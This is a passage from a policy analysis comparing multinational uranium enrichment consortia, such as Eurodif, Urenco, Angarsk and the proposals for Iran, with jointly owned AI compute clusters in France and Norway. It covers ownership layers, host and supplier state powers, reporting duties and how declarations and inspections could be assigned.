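Urenco's partners were on good terms before they shared a plant, and France had little to fear from Belgium or Spain. Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, was meant for a wider group of countries, and diplomats have repeatedly proposed similar arrangements for Iran. Angarsk attracted few members, and no plant has been built under any of the proposals for Iran.

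### The options in 2005

In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, appointed a group of experts to study how states could share sensitive nuclear plants. In their February 2005 report, INFCIRC/640, they praised Eurodif's record and compared a national enrichment plant under existing safeguards with five ways of sharing enrichment.

| Option | Effect on supply | Effect on proliferation |
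|---|---|---|
| Enrichment companies guarantee supply to states that give up building their own plants | Easy to arrange, but a private firm's promise may lack credibility | Spreads no know-how |
| A group of governments guarantees supply | More reassuring, but harder to negotiate | Spreads no know-how |
| The IAEA guarantees supply | Broadest backing, but its Board must approve | Spreads no know-how, and customers would probably have to renounce enrichment |
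| A state turns its national plant into a multinational one | Needs several such plants in politically different countries | May bring in safeguards where none applied, but foreign partners may learn the technology |
| Several states build a new plant together | Pools money and expertise, but the plant may struggle to compete | Partners watch one another, but more people may learn the technology |

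The group thought the market already met most countries' needs. Within two years, one Finnish nuclear power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. Guarantees could help a country that feared its supply would be cut off for political reasons, though an IAEA guarantee would depend on the 35 governments on the agency's Board instead of one supplier.

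A new joint plant therefore needs a justification other than a fuel shortage. The experts justified it on non-proliferation grounds, because staff from several countries would scrutinise each other's work and the IAEA could concentrate its inspectors on fewer, larger sites. They also warned that partners might misuse what they learned from cooperating. They thought Urenco's model suited partners that had each developed their own technology, and that Eurodif's was better when most partners had not.

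The group preferred voluntary participation. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects each party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the experts said that a rule confining enrichment to multinational plants would change the treaty's bargain. But if participation is voluntary, a government that wants the option of building weapons can decline to join.

### Angarsk

In 2005 Russia proposed that Iran share ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian territory. When that proposal failed, Russia opened the idea to other countries (Loukianova 2008, *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*). President Vladimir Putin announced a network of international fuel centres in January 2006. The first, a joint venture between the Russian company Tekhsnabeksport and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, was incorporated in September 2007, according to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*.

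Ukraine completed its entry in October 2010. Its state concern Nuclear Fuel paid 2.6 million rubles for 10% of the shares, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, then held 80% and Kazakhstan held 10%. Armenia had signed an agreement with Russia in February 2008 but had not yet taken a share.

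France had needed a holding company to get a majority of the votes in Eurodif, but Russia did not need one to get a majority at Angarsk. Russian company law normally requires three quarters of the votes to change a company's charter, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine together had too few votes to block even a charter change.

Ukraine seems to have bought something closer to a membership than a part of an enrichment plant. At 2.6 million rubles for a tenth of the shares, the whole company was worth 26 million rubles, which was then less than $1 million and a tiny fraction of what an enrichment plant costs.

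#### Who could join

Foreign members get no access to Russian enrichment technology. This is stricter than black-box supply, where the recipient runs the machines. Russia also limited membership to countries not planning to develop sensitive nuclear technology of their own. Kazakhstan and Armenia promised not to enrich uranium at home.

The condition makes sense for non-proliferation, but it excluded Iran, the country that had prompted the idea, unless Iran first gave up its own programme. Loukianova asked whether the centre mattered if Iran and other "countries of concern" stayed out. The countries that did show interest wanted more than enriched uranium. Armenia's package included a joint venture to look for and mine uranium, help with the safety of its existing reactor, and a Russian commitment to stand ready to build another.

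#### What the IAEA may inspect

Russia's original concept would have placed the centre's enrichment capacity under IAEA safeguards and involved the agency in its management. The practical arrangement was narrower and would put only the nuclear material at the centre under safeguards. In January 2008 Russia wrote to the IAEA about adding the centre to the list of Russian sites that the agency could choose to inspect, but the two sides still had no agreement in October.

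World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* later described the facility as under IAEA safeguards. It is unclear how often inspectors go there, if at all. The agency may decide not to inspect, as it may at Urenco's American plant. Inspections limited to the centre's uranium would also give the foreign shareholders little information about the Russian machines that enriched it.

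#### Kazakhstan and Ukraine

Kazakhstan had a much larger stake in a different company with a similar name, the Uranium Enrichment Center. Kazatomprom owned half of it and sold all but one share to its Russian partner, TVEL, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). The remaining share let Kazatomprom continue cooperating with Rosatom. The sale did not affect the international centre, in which both countries were still active in January 2020.

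Ukraine relied mainly on Russia for enrichment when it agreed to join. On 5 February 2023, almost a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre that run until 2073, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*. It is not clear whether Ukraine has sold its 10% stake, lost it or still holds it.

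Whatever happened to Ukraine's shares, they were no longer much use as an assurance of fuel. At Eurodif, France had refused to supply Iran, a shareholder it distrusted, whereas at Angarsk the shareholder imposed sanctions on the company it partly owned, because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Ukraine had risked far less money than Iran had.

### Four proposals for Iran

The proposals for Iran differ most on where the plant would be. They leave much undecided, so some entries in the table are inferences.

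| Proposal | Location | Operator | Technology holder | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's offer, 2005 | Russia | Presumably Russia | Russia | IAEA, if Russia offered the plant and the agency chose it |
| Iran's suggestion, 2006 | Iran | A French-led consortium | Unspecified | IAEA, with French companies monitoring from inside |
| Iran's proposal, May 2025 | Iran | Iran | Iran, with access for its partners | IAEA, with foreign representatives at the site |
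| American proposal, May 2025 | Undefined, but the United States wanted it outside Iran | Undefined | Undefined | IAEA and the United States |

Russia's 2005 offer would have put Iran back in much the same position as at Eurodif. In October 2006 Mohammad Saeedi, deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, suggested on French radio that France instead set up a consortium to enrich uranium in Iran, with Eurodif and Areva taking part so that France could monitor the work. The consortium was never formed, and in December the Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment.

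#### The regional consortium of 2025

The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a regional consortium to the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, in Oman on 11 May 2025. It would include Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Iran would enrich the uranium. The Gulf states would hold shares and get access to the technology, and foreign representatives would be at the site, according to The Week's *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2025), which drew on a New York Times story. Witkoff's spokesman denied the story.

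Within three weeks the United States had made a consortium part of its own written proposal. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credits Oman with the idea. The membership was open, and Qatar and Turkey were also possible partners. The terms, which Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) published, included these:

- Iran could not develop enrichment beyond what civilian purposes required.
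- It would temporarily reduce its enrichment level to 3%.
- Its underground enrichment plants would stop operating for an agreed period.
- Its plants above ground could temporarily enrich only to the level needed for reactor fuel.

The proposal did not clearly say where the consortium's own plant would be. Axios saw that this might help both governments, since the United States could say that Iran was no longer enriching because a wider group would oversee the work, while Iran could say that enrichment continued on its soil. But the ambiguity could last only until somebody had to choose a site. An Iranian official told Axios that a consortium outside the country was "certainly doomed to fail". *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) reports that on 4 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal and said that halting enrichment inside Iran was out of the question. Israel and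 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month.

The expert group's advice is hard to apply here. Of the consortium's likely members, Iran had a large centrifuge programme and its Gulf neighbours did not, which suggests the Eurodif model. But if the plant were in Iran, Iran would take France's place as host, operator and technology holder. Unlike France's partners, Iran's partners would have to worry that the plant might help the host get nuclear weapons.

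Iran's offer to share its technology would give the Gulf states more influence and a better understanding of the plant, but it could also help them build their own centrifuges.

Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued after the bombing that a consortium had become the most compelling way forward. It proposed that Iran make the centrifuges and that enrichment take place in a neutral country or on an Iranian island. A neutral host would prevent Iran from simply taking over the shared plant, but Iran would still have a centrifuge factory, and inspectors would need to account for every machine that left it. An island might make it easier to monitor the movement of people and equipment, but Iran would remain the host.

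### The talks in 2026

A consortium was still under discussion in late February 2026, just before the next war. A senior Iranian official told Reuters then that Iran would seriously consider helping to create one, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran would also send half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and dilute the rest. In return, it wanted an end to sanctions and American recognition of its right to enrich.

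The proposal Iran brought to Geneva on 26 February, two days before the United States and Israel attacked, seems to have been for a national programme rather than a shared one. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) describes a pause of several years, after which Iran would enrich uranium to as much as 20% for its own research reactors, using up to 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges. Its description of the proposal mentions no foreign partners.

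#### Iran's existing uranium

Much of the negotiation since the war has concerned uranium that Iran had already enriched. In June 2025 it had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which contains:

440.9 × 0.60 = about 265 kg of uranium-235

That is more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Diluting this stock or sending it abroad would remove an immediate danger but would not settle who may enrich uranium in future. A consortium would address future enrichment but not the existing stock, so a proposal for either measure is not evidence that the other is under discussion.

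On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that set dilution in Iran, under IAEA supervision, as the minimum for the existing uranium. It left enrichment to a final agreement (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). In September Iran reportedly offered both to dilute highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party (Harisi, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, 2026). *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes a draft framework that also included a transfer abroad as an option. But on 11 November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

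#### Future enrichment

President Donald Trump suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of Iranian enrichment, while Iran wanted a shorter one. In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) described a Qatari and Pakistani initiative to cap enrichment in Iran at 3.67%. This is weak evidence, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying unnamed sources from Al Arabiya. Even if the report is accurate, a cap would limit a national programme without bringing in foreign owners.

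None of these accounts of the post-war talks mentions a consortium, but negotiators have kept important details secret and may not have dropped the idea. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reports that mediators had given Iran "concrete proposals" on the future of its programme by 5 November, but that officials would not describe them. Al-Monitor's *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reports that Iran sent the United States its own proposal through Qatar that day, also without publishing the details.

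### What foreign staff could prevent

Supporters of a plant in Iran could argue that foreign staff would make cheating visible. The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* describes a similar rationale for the American plan, in which the partners would watch one another and the IAEA would watch them all. Technicians who work at a plant every day have many more chances to notice a new pipe than an inspector who enters the cascade halls 4 to 12 times a year. If the host sent the foreign staff home, their governments would know at once.

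This depends on what the foreign staff do. An engineer who helps run the cascades could notice a change that a shareholder's representative in an office would miss. But the engineer would also learn far more about the technology, so better monitoring comes with a greater risk of another leak like Khan's.

The objection is that the host can still take the plant. The expert group called this "breakout" and gave the example of a host expelling the multinational staff, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and running the plant without international control. The foreign staff would provide a warning, but the value of that warning depends on how long the host then needs to make material for a weapon.

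Suppose the plant has a capacity of 120,000 SWU a year, enough for one large reactor, and holds some finished fuel-grade uranium at 3.75%. With tails of 0.2%, turning that into a significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 2,100 SWU:

2,100 ÷ 120,000 × 365 = about 6 days

Production would take about 13 days at half the ideal rate, as in Goldston and colleagues' model, plus the time to rearrange the cascades. The host would need about 700 kg of the fuel-grade uranium, which the plant makes in less than two weeks. If the partners shipped the product out promptly and the host had to start from natural uranium, production would take about three times as long. Where the product is stored may therefore matter as much as who works at the plant. Iran's February 2026 offer not to accumulate enriched uranium gas would have helped in the same way.

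A warning is useful only if other governments can act on it. After the June 2025 war, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, although its safeguards agreement requires it to let them in. A year later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was still no plan for access. This shows that a state can openly refuse inspections for a long time, but it is limited evidence of how governments would respond to the seizure of a shared plant, because they had already attacked the Iranian sites.

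#### Keeping the skills

The host would also keep its trained engineers. Urenco's partners reduced this risk by dividing the work. A 1993 reorganisation concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and centrifuge research in Germany. The expert group thought a partner that withdrew would struggle to make centrifuges for new capacity and to rebuild its research.

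That protection would be much weaker in Iran, which has made centrifuges for decades. Davenport expected the Iranian government to retain the knowledge needed for nuclear weapons, and probably some of the key materials, even after the 2026 war. The partners could supply foreign centrifuges as black boxes, but Iran could still use its own design in a second, secret plant. Foreign staff at the shared plant would be unlikely to find the secret one, so inspectors would need the wider access of the Additional Protocol even if Iran had partners.

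## Who owns, runs and supplies jointly owned AI clusters

The operator of an enrichment plant decides what the machines produce, but a tenant usually decides what an AI cluster runs, and that tenant may own neither the chips nor the building. To learn what a cluster is doing, a government first has to find out which company controls which part of it.

### The layers of a cluster

In August 2025 Aker, a Norwegian investment company, and Nscale, a London company that rents out AI chips, notified Norway's competition authority of a joint project at Narvik, in the north of the country. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025) lists three companies the two would jointly control: one for the data centre, one for the chips and one for the joint venture itself. Keeping the chips in their own company makes them easier to finance or sell separately from the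 building.

The filing also says customers can get computing power by buying chips and installing them in somebody else's data centre, or by renting virtual servers over the internet and leaving the provider to maintain the equipment. They can also rent time on AI chips that the provider has bought, which spreads their cost over several customers.

A cluster has six layers, and each can have a different controller.

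| Layer | What its controller can decide |
|---|---|
| Land and power | Whether the site goes ahead and how much electricity it gets |
| Building | Who may enter, and how to house and cool the machines |
| Chips | Who may use the computing capacity, and when to replace it |
| Cloud software | Which jobs run on which chips, and what records to keep |
| Tenant | What to train or run |
| Model weights | Who may copy or use the finished model |

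The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. They can leave the country over a cable while the chips stay where they are.

An electricity supplier can measure how much power a building draws but can't tell which model is using it. The company that runs the cloud software knows more because it assigns jobs to chips. But if a tenant rents whole machines and installs its own software, the tenant may hold the most useful records.

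### Campus IA, near Paris

In May 2025 four partners announced a joint venture to build Europe's largest AI campus, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). The partners are MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund; Bpifrance, the French public investment bank; Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models; and Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips. The site is at Fouju, a village about 45 km south-east of Paris.

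MGX owns 70% of Campus IA, Bpifrance 25%, Nvidia 4% and Mistral 1%, according to *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship “sovereign” data center project* (Petitjean, 2026). The article is openly hostile to MGX, but Petitjean worked out the stakes from partly redacted official filings in the French company register. Campus IA's own file for a public consultation, *Dossier de concertation publique* (2025), names the four shareholders but not the size of their stakes.

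The three minority shareholders together have:

25% + 4% + 1% = 30%

If the two-thirds rule that applied to Eurodif also applies to Campus IA, they could not stop MGX from changing the company's statutes even if all three voted against it. The shareholders' agreement might give Bpifrance a veto, but it is confidential. Petitjean reports that at the public meetings in Fouju the developers refused to explain what influence Bpifrance and the government had, calling this a trade secret.

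An MGX executive, Thibaud Desfossés, runs Campus IA. Bpifrance has at least one seat on the board, which one of its directors declared under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2026)). Campus IA's file describes the bank's presence as a guarantee that French strategic interests will be fully protected. A quarter of the shares and a board seat do not guarantee this unless the secret agreement gives the bank something more.

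MGX's 70% stake also covers less than it seems, because Campus IA is mainly a land developer. It buys and prepares the site, builds the power connections, roads and fibre links, and charges data-centre operators for services once they move in. The file does not name these operators. According to the file, the whole project will cost about €50 billion, including servers and chips, and several groups of investors are expected to pay for it. Whoever buys the chips may therefore have different owners from Campus IA, although Petitjean found thirteen affiliated companies that could end up holding some of the buildings or equipment.

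Mistral, the first customer, secured up to 200 MW in June 2026, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timetable from Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the local group of municipalities. Mistral holds 1% of the shares but could use about 14% of the 1,400 MW planned for the site. Nvidia presumably supplies the chips, but the partners have not published how many there will be or who will own them.

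There is no cluster at Fouju yet. The 2025 plan was to start building in mid-2026 and deliver the first three data centres in early 2028, at a cost of about €8 billion. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* describes the project as still only a plan in June 2026. The September timetable puts the first phase of works in 2027 and 2028. As of October 2025, the contract with RTE, the French grid operator, covered the first 700 MW, and the rest may require a stronger grid. The partners have also announced a second site and a goal of 3,000 MW across France (Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026)).

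### Narvik, where the joint venture has ended

The Norwegian project began as a joint venture owned equally by Aker and Nscale, which completed the deal in October 2025 (Aker, 2025). Aker had no data-centre business, but its subsidiaries owned companies with possible sites, including the one at Kvandal in Narvik where Nscale is now building. Nscale already rented out chips from a smaller Norwegian data centre.

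The joint venture lasted less than six months. In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half for shares in Nscale and invested another $350 million in the company. According to Aker (2026), Nscale now owns the whole project and the joint venture agreement has ended. Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, with 27.3% of the share capital, and Aker's chief executive is vice chair of Nscale's board.

Aker expected a later acquisition by Nscale to reduce this to about 25.8% (Aker (2026)). English company law normally requires three quarters of the votes to change a company's constitution, so a shareholder with more than a quarter can block a change. Aker may not keep that power for long. In September Nscale filed to list its shares in New York (Nscale (2026)), hoping to raise up to $3 billion. At its March valuation of $14.6 billion, and if all the shares sold were new, Aker's part would fall to:

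25.8% × 14.6 ÷ (14.6 + 3) = about 21%

Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* describes a later joint venture between Nscale and another Norwegian partner, the regional energy group Nordkraft. The venture, Nordscale Operations, will manage only the data-centre facilities, and the companies' shares in it are undisclosed.

#### Tenants and chips

Aker and Nscale launched the project as Stargate Norway in July 2025 with the American AI developer OpenAI. They planned 230 MW of capacity and hoped to add 290 MW later, according to Skadden's *Aker ASA To Launch AI Facility With Nscale and OpenAI* (2025). They aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026 (Nscale).

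Microsoft is now the only tenant whose position is clear. It signed a five-year contract worth $6.2 billion in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2026 Nscale agreed to add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to Microsoft's lease, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's role is uncertain. The trade site Datacenter Forum ran the headline "Stargate Norway: OpenAI out, Microsoft in", but *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as a customer in September 2026.

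Nvidia also owns more than 5% of Nscale through non-voting shares, and in September Nscale agreed to issue it another $1 billion in convertible loan notes or non-voting shares. Nscale warns investors in its listing papers that it depends heavily on Nvidia for chips. Nvidia can influence the company without a vote because Nscale would struggle to expand without those chips.

Fenstad reported that the building firm Hent had contracts for three buildings at Narvik with a combined capacity of 100 MW. Work had begun, with completion planned for 2027. The three buildings would provide less than half of the original 230 MW, and the target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 no longer looks achievable. In May, lenders including the Norwegian export credit agency committed $790 million, with an option to provide another $790 million for a further 115 MW (Nscale (2026)).

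### Closer to Urenco or to Eurodif?

Several entries in the following table are inferences, because the companies disclose much more about their investors than about who will run the machines.

| Layer | Campus IA | Narvik |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Campus IA, with a connection from RTE | Nscale, at a site from Aker's holdings |
| Building | Separate data-centre operators, still unnamed in 2025 | Nscale, with Nordscale Operations managing the facilities |
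| Chips | Nvidia presumably supplies them; owner undisclosed | Nvidia supplies them and Nscale rents them out |
| Cloud software | Undisclosed | Nscale or Microsoft; division undisclosed |
| Tenant | Mistral, for up to 200 MW | Microsoft; OpenAI's role unclear |
| Model weights | Presumably Mistral, for its own models | Presumably Microsoft or its customers |

The foreign investor has the majority in Campus IA at Fouju, whereas the host had the voting majority in Eurodif and the foreign shareholders had little say. The host's public bank has 25% of Campus IA, the same share that Sofidif once held in Eurodif.

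But MGX's position is much weaker than France's was. France had the votes, the territory and the technology, while MGX depends on France for the site and probably on Nvidia for the chips. MGX's majority lets it decide how Campus IA spends money and which companies are allowed on the site. If relations between France and the United Arab Emirates broke down, France could freeze MGX's dividends, as it froze Iran's.

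The Narvik venture briefly resembled Urenco more closely. In competition law, joint control normally means that each parent can block major business decisions, so neither Aker nor Nscale could have run the venture alone. But Aker and Nscale were private companies protecting their investments. Urenco's owners also merged their national businesses into one group. The governments kept their vetoes because a treaty governed the company, whereas Aker's veto came from the joint venture agreement and ended with it.

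The exchange also gave Aker less reason to put Narvik first. Aker used to earn half the profit from Narvik, and now earns about a quarter of the profit from a group whose largest project is in West Virginia, where Anthropic, another American AI developer, has agreed to rent $45 billion worth of computing. Aker still describes itself as a long-term Norwegian owner.

### What the host state can compel

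France would have a say at Fouju even without Bpifrance's shares, because Campus IA needs a change to the local land-use plan, building permits and an authorisation under water law. Each data centre also needs an environmental permit, partly because it has emergency generators. None of these permits is required because of the chips, so French officials learn a lot about noise, water and diesel engines from the procedures but very little about computing.

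Electricity offers more direct control. RTE will build its own 400,000-volt substation inside the campus, and a cluster stops at once without power. Norway has similar control over Nscale's expansion. Fenstad reports that the company is in the national grid operator Statnett's queue for capacity at other sites, including 1,000 MW for one data centre at Helgeland. Refusing power can prevent or stop an activity, but it does not reveal what the activity was.

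The host state's police can also enter the building and seize the machines if a court or the law allows it. How much they would learn depends on who holds the encryption keys. Arnaud Caudoux, Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, told the parliamentary inquiry that the bank encrypts the data it stores with American cloud companies and keeps the keys on its own servers. He said the American government could not read the data even if it got into the companies' machines.

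The same method would protect a foreign tenant from the host. If Microsoft kept its keys outside Norway, officials who seized the disks at Narvik might be unable to read the weights on them. The officials would still have the chips, which could run other models. Encryption also protects the weights less reliably while a model is running, because ordinary chips have to decrypt data before computing with it.

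France also has a framework agreement with the United Arab Emirates. According to Campus IA's file, the agreement guarantees that the campus will include a sovereign cloud, meaning one that keeps its data in France. The file does not specify what France could do if MGX failed to provide it.

### What the home and supplier states can compel

A supplier state can block chips before they arrive by refusing an export licence. American export policy has changed quickly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. The Trump administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from stricter licensing worldwide to controls on a few smuggling hubs. Petitjean notes that the United States lifted restrictions on sending the most advanced chips to the United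 Arab Emirates. A cluster in France with a majority owner in Abu Dhabi could be affected by American policy towards either country.

Export controls can also apply to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. PYMNTS wrote that the measure blocked the company from releasing the models. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

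An executive order that month had created only a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Just Security pointed out that the order invoked no law allowing compulsory licensing, and expected the courts to block any attempt at it. Export-control law gave the government another route. After the action against Anthropic, the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

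If Microsoft had been offering one of the withdrawn models to European customers from Narvik, it would have had to stop. The American government would not have needed Norway's consent or access to the building, and Nscale and Aker could not have prevented the interruption. The chips could have kept running other models, so the interruption would have hurt that model's customers more than the cluster's owners.

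Mistral is less exposed to this kind of order because it is a French company that develops its own models. It still needs American chips, however. The United States cannot simply remove chips already in France, but it can refuse to license replacements. The June action is therefore stronger evidence of American control over American models than of American control over every cluster with Nvidia chips.

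#### Powers over companies

Governments can also give orders to companies based in their territory. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad, and this could include Microsoft's data at Narvik. Bpifrance responded to this risk by holding the encryption keys itself. That protects secrets, but it would not keep a service running if the provider cut it off. The French inquiry's rapporteur called this the risk of a "kill switch".

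The Emirati government influences Campus IA through ownership. Petitjean reports that the president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, heads MGX. The government therefore hardly needs a legal order to affect how the fund uses its 70% stake. Britain, Nscale's home state, can regulate the company but has no comparable stake.

### Who has to report what

The companies already have to disclose a good deal, mostly about money and energy.

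| Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment | Use of energy, water, renewable power and waste heat | The public |
| Applicants for environmental permits at Fouju | Environmental effects of the site and its buildings | French authorities |
| Aker and Nscale, when they took joint control at Narvik | The owners, their businesses and the markets concerned | Norwegian competition authority |
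| Aker, as a listed company | Important news about its investments | Investors in Oslo |
| Nscale, in applying for its American listing | Finances, large shareholders, major contracts and risks | US securities regulator and investors |

Model developers have the duties closest to a declaration of use. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model for the European market with more than 10²⁵ calculations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If Mistral trained such a model at Fouju, Mistral would have to report it, but MGX would have no such duty as a shareholder, nor would Campus IA as the site's developer.

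Energy figures cannot supply the missing information, because a building that draws 100 MW all year could be training one large model or answering questions from millions of users.

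## Assigning declarations and inspections at a jointly owned AI cluster

Researchers have proposed chip registries, declarations and inspections to show governments what AI clusters are computing, often with the IAEA as a model. They have written much less about who should make the declarations when a cluster has several owners.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory) come up often, but the review mentions no enrichment consortium. The IAEA is a useful precedent for inspections, but it is less useful for deciding which of several companies should report, because at a plant like Almelo, Euratom's rules settle that before IAEA inspectors arrive.

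### Proposals for shared and monitored clusters

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. The agency would monitor firms and clusters, as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants, whereas a rival proposal would have an international body certify whole countries. A separate agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not comply with the agency's safeguards.

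Members would track the chips through a registry, which could start with reports from only six large companies. If someone diverted a chip, the last recorded holder would be responsible. This rule is simple when one company buys and runs the chips. At a cluster with separate companies for the building and the chips, as Aker and Nscale first planned at Narvik, governments would have to decide which company counts as the holder.

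Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build clusters and train the most advanced models together. His main precedent is the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led aircraft programme with three tiers of partner countries. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American government would probably make the decisions, though allies could object or leave.

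He compares this partnership to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Members would either use the finished model online or receive its weights through licensed organisations, and monitors would have to check those organisations for copying. He does not discuss Urenco, Eurodif or Euratom, but the arrangement would be close to Eurodif's, with the United States in France's place. Iran's long effort to recover its loan suggests that the right to leave is weak protection for a partner that has already paid. America's allies would still have more bargaining power than Eurodif's shareholders did, because Dutch companies make the essential chipmaking machines and Taiwanese companies make the chips.

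*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies develop advanced models together without the United States or China. The partnership would have a few core facilities, and members could receive licences in proportion to their contributions. The paper's precedents are CERN, Airbus, the ITER fusion project, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. Urenco would have been a good addition, since its partners also pooled a sensitive technology to depend less on American supply.

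The *Blueprint* relies on ownership and has no rules for declarations or inspections. It advises members to use as little foreign-owned computing as possible, because a foreign provider could read their data, tamper with their models or cut them off. It adds in a note that this advice may change if better verification makes it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the machines. Good inspections could therefore make foreign co-owners more acceptable.

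Two related proposals also focus on membership and control. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) recommends a European institution ultimately controlled by its member countries, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues for a multinational partnership from Sweden's point of view.

Papers on verification, by contrast, emphasize inspections and chip registries more than reports of computing use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports of computing use, and three would re-run declared work to check it. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather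 AI chips into monitored facilities and switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out institutional design and do not assess the legal, commercial or sovereignty problems that co-ownership creates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that a known chip owner cooperates with the inspectors. A cluster with two owners and a foreign tenant does not fit that assumption well.

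### An invented cluster

The cluster described here and its division of duties are invented for illustration. No government has adopted them, and none of the works above proposes them.

In a hypothetical case, a company in the host state runs 100,000 AI chips. A foreign cloud firm owns 60% of the company and a host-state fund owns 40%. The chips come from a third state, and a tenant from a fourth state rents all of them. The cluster would draw about 100 megawatts and be about the size of each of the five "gigafactories" that, according to Abecassis and colleagues, the EU planned for 2027.

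Suppose the four states have agreed that all declarations go to one joint inspectorate, much as operators in the EU report to the European Commission. Each duty has one party responsible for reporting.

| Duty | Reporter | Main rival | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Operator | Chip supplier | Monthly, and before any chip leaves the site |
| Workload declarations | Tenant | Operator | Before a large run, then weekly |
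| Site access | Host state's authority | Operator | Two hours after a request |
| Protection of secrets | Operator | Tenant | One day after a suspected leak |
| Changed ownership or withdrawal | Foreign cloud firm | Operator | 90 days before the change, or at once if it is sudden |

Only the last duty depends on who owns the shares. Under a two-thirds rule like the one in French company law, the cloud firm could not change the company's statutes on its own, and the fund could block a change. But neither would learn from its shareholding what the tenant was training.

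According to ICLE, an American policy institute, France and 25 chief executives of European cloud companies urged the European Commission to apply ownership and "effective control" tests to the cloud market. Such tests can help a government choose its suppliers, but they are a poor way to decide who should report on a jointly owned cluster, because a majority shareholder may know less about the machines than the technician who replaces them.

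#### Chip counts

The operator should count the chips because its staff install, repair and remove them. It should do so even if the owners put the chips into a separate company.

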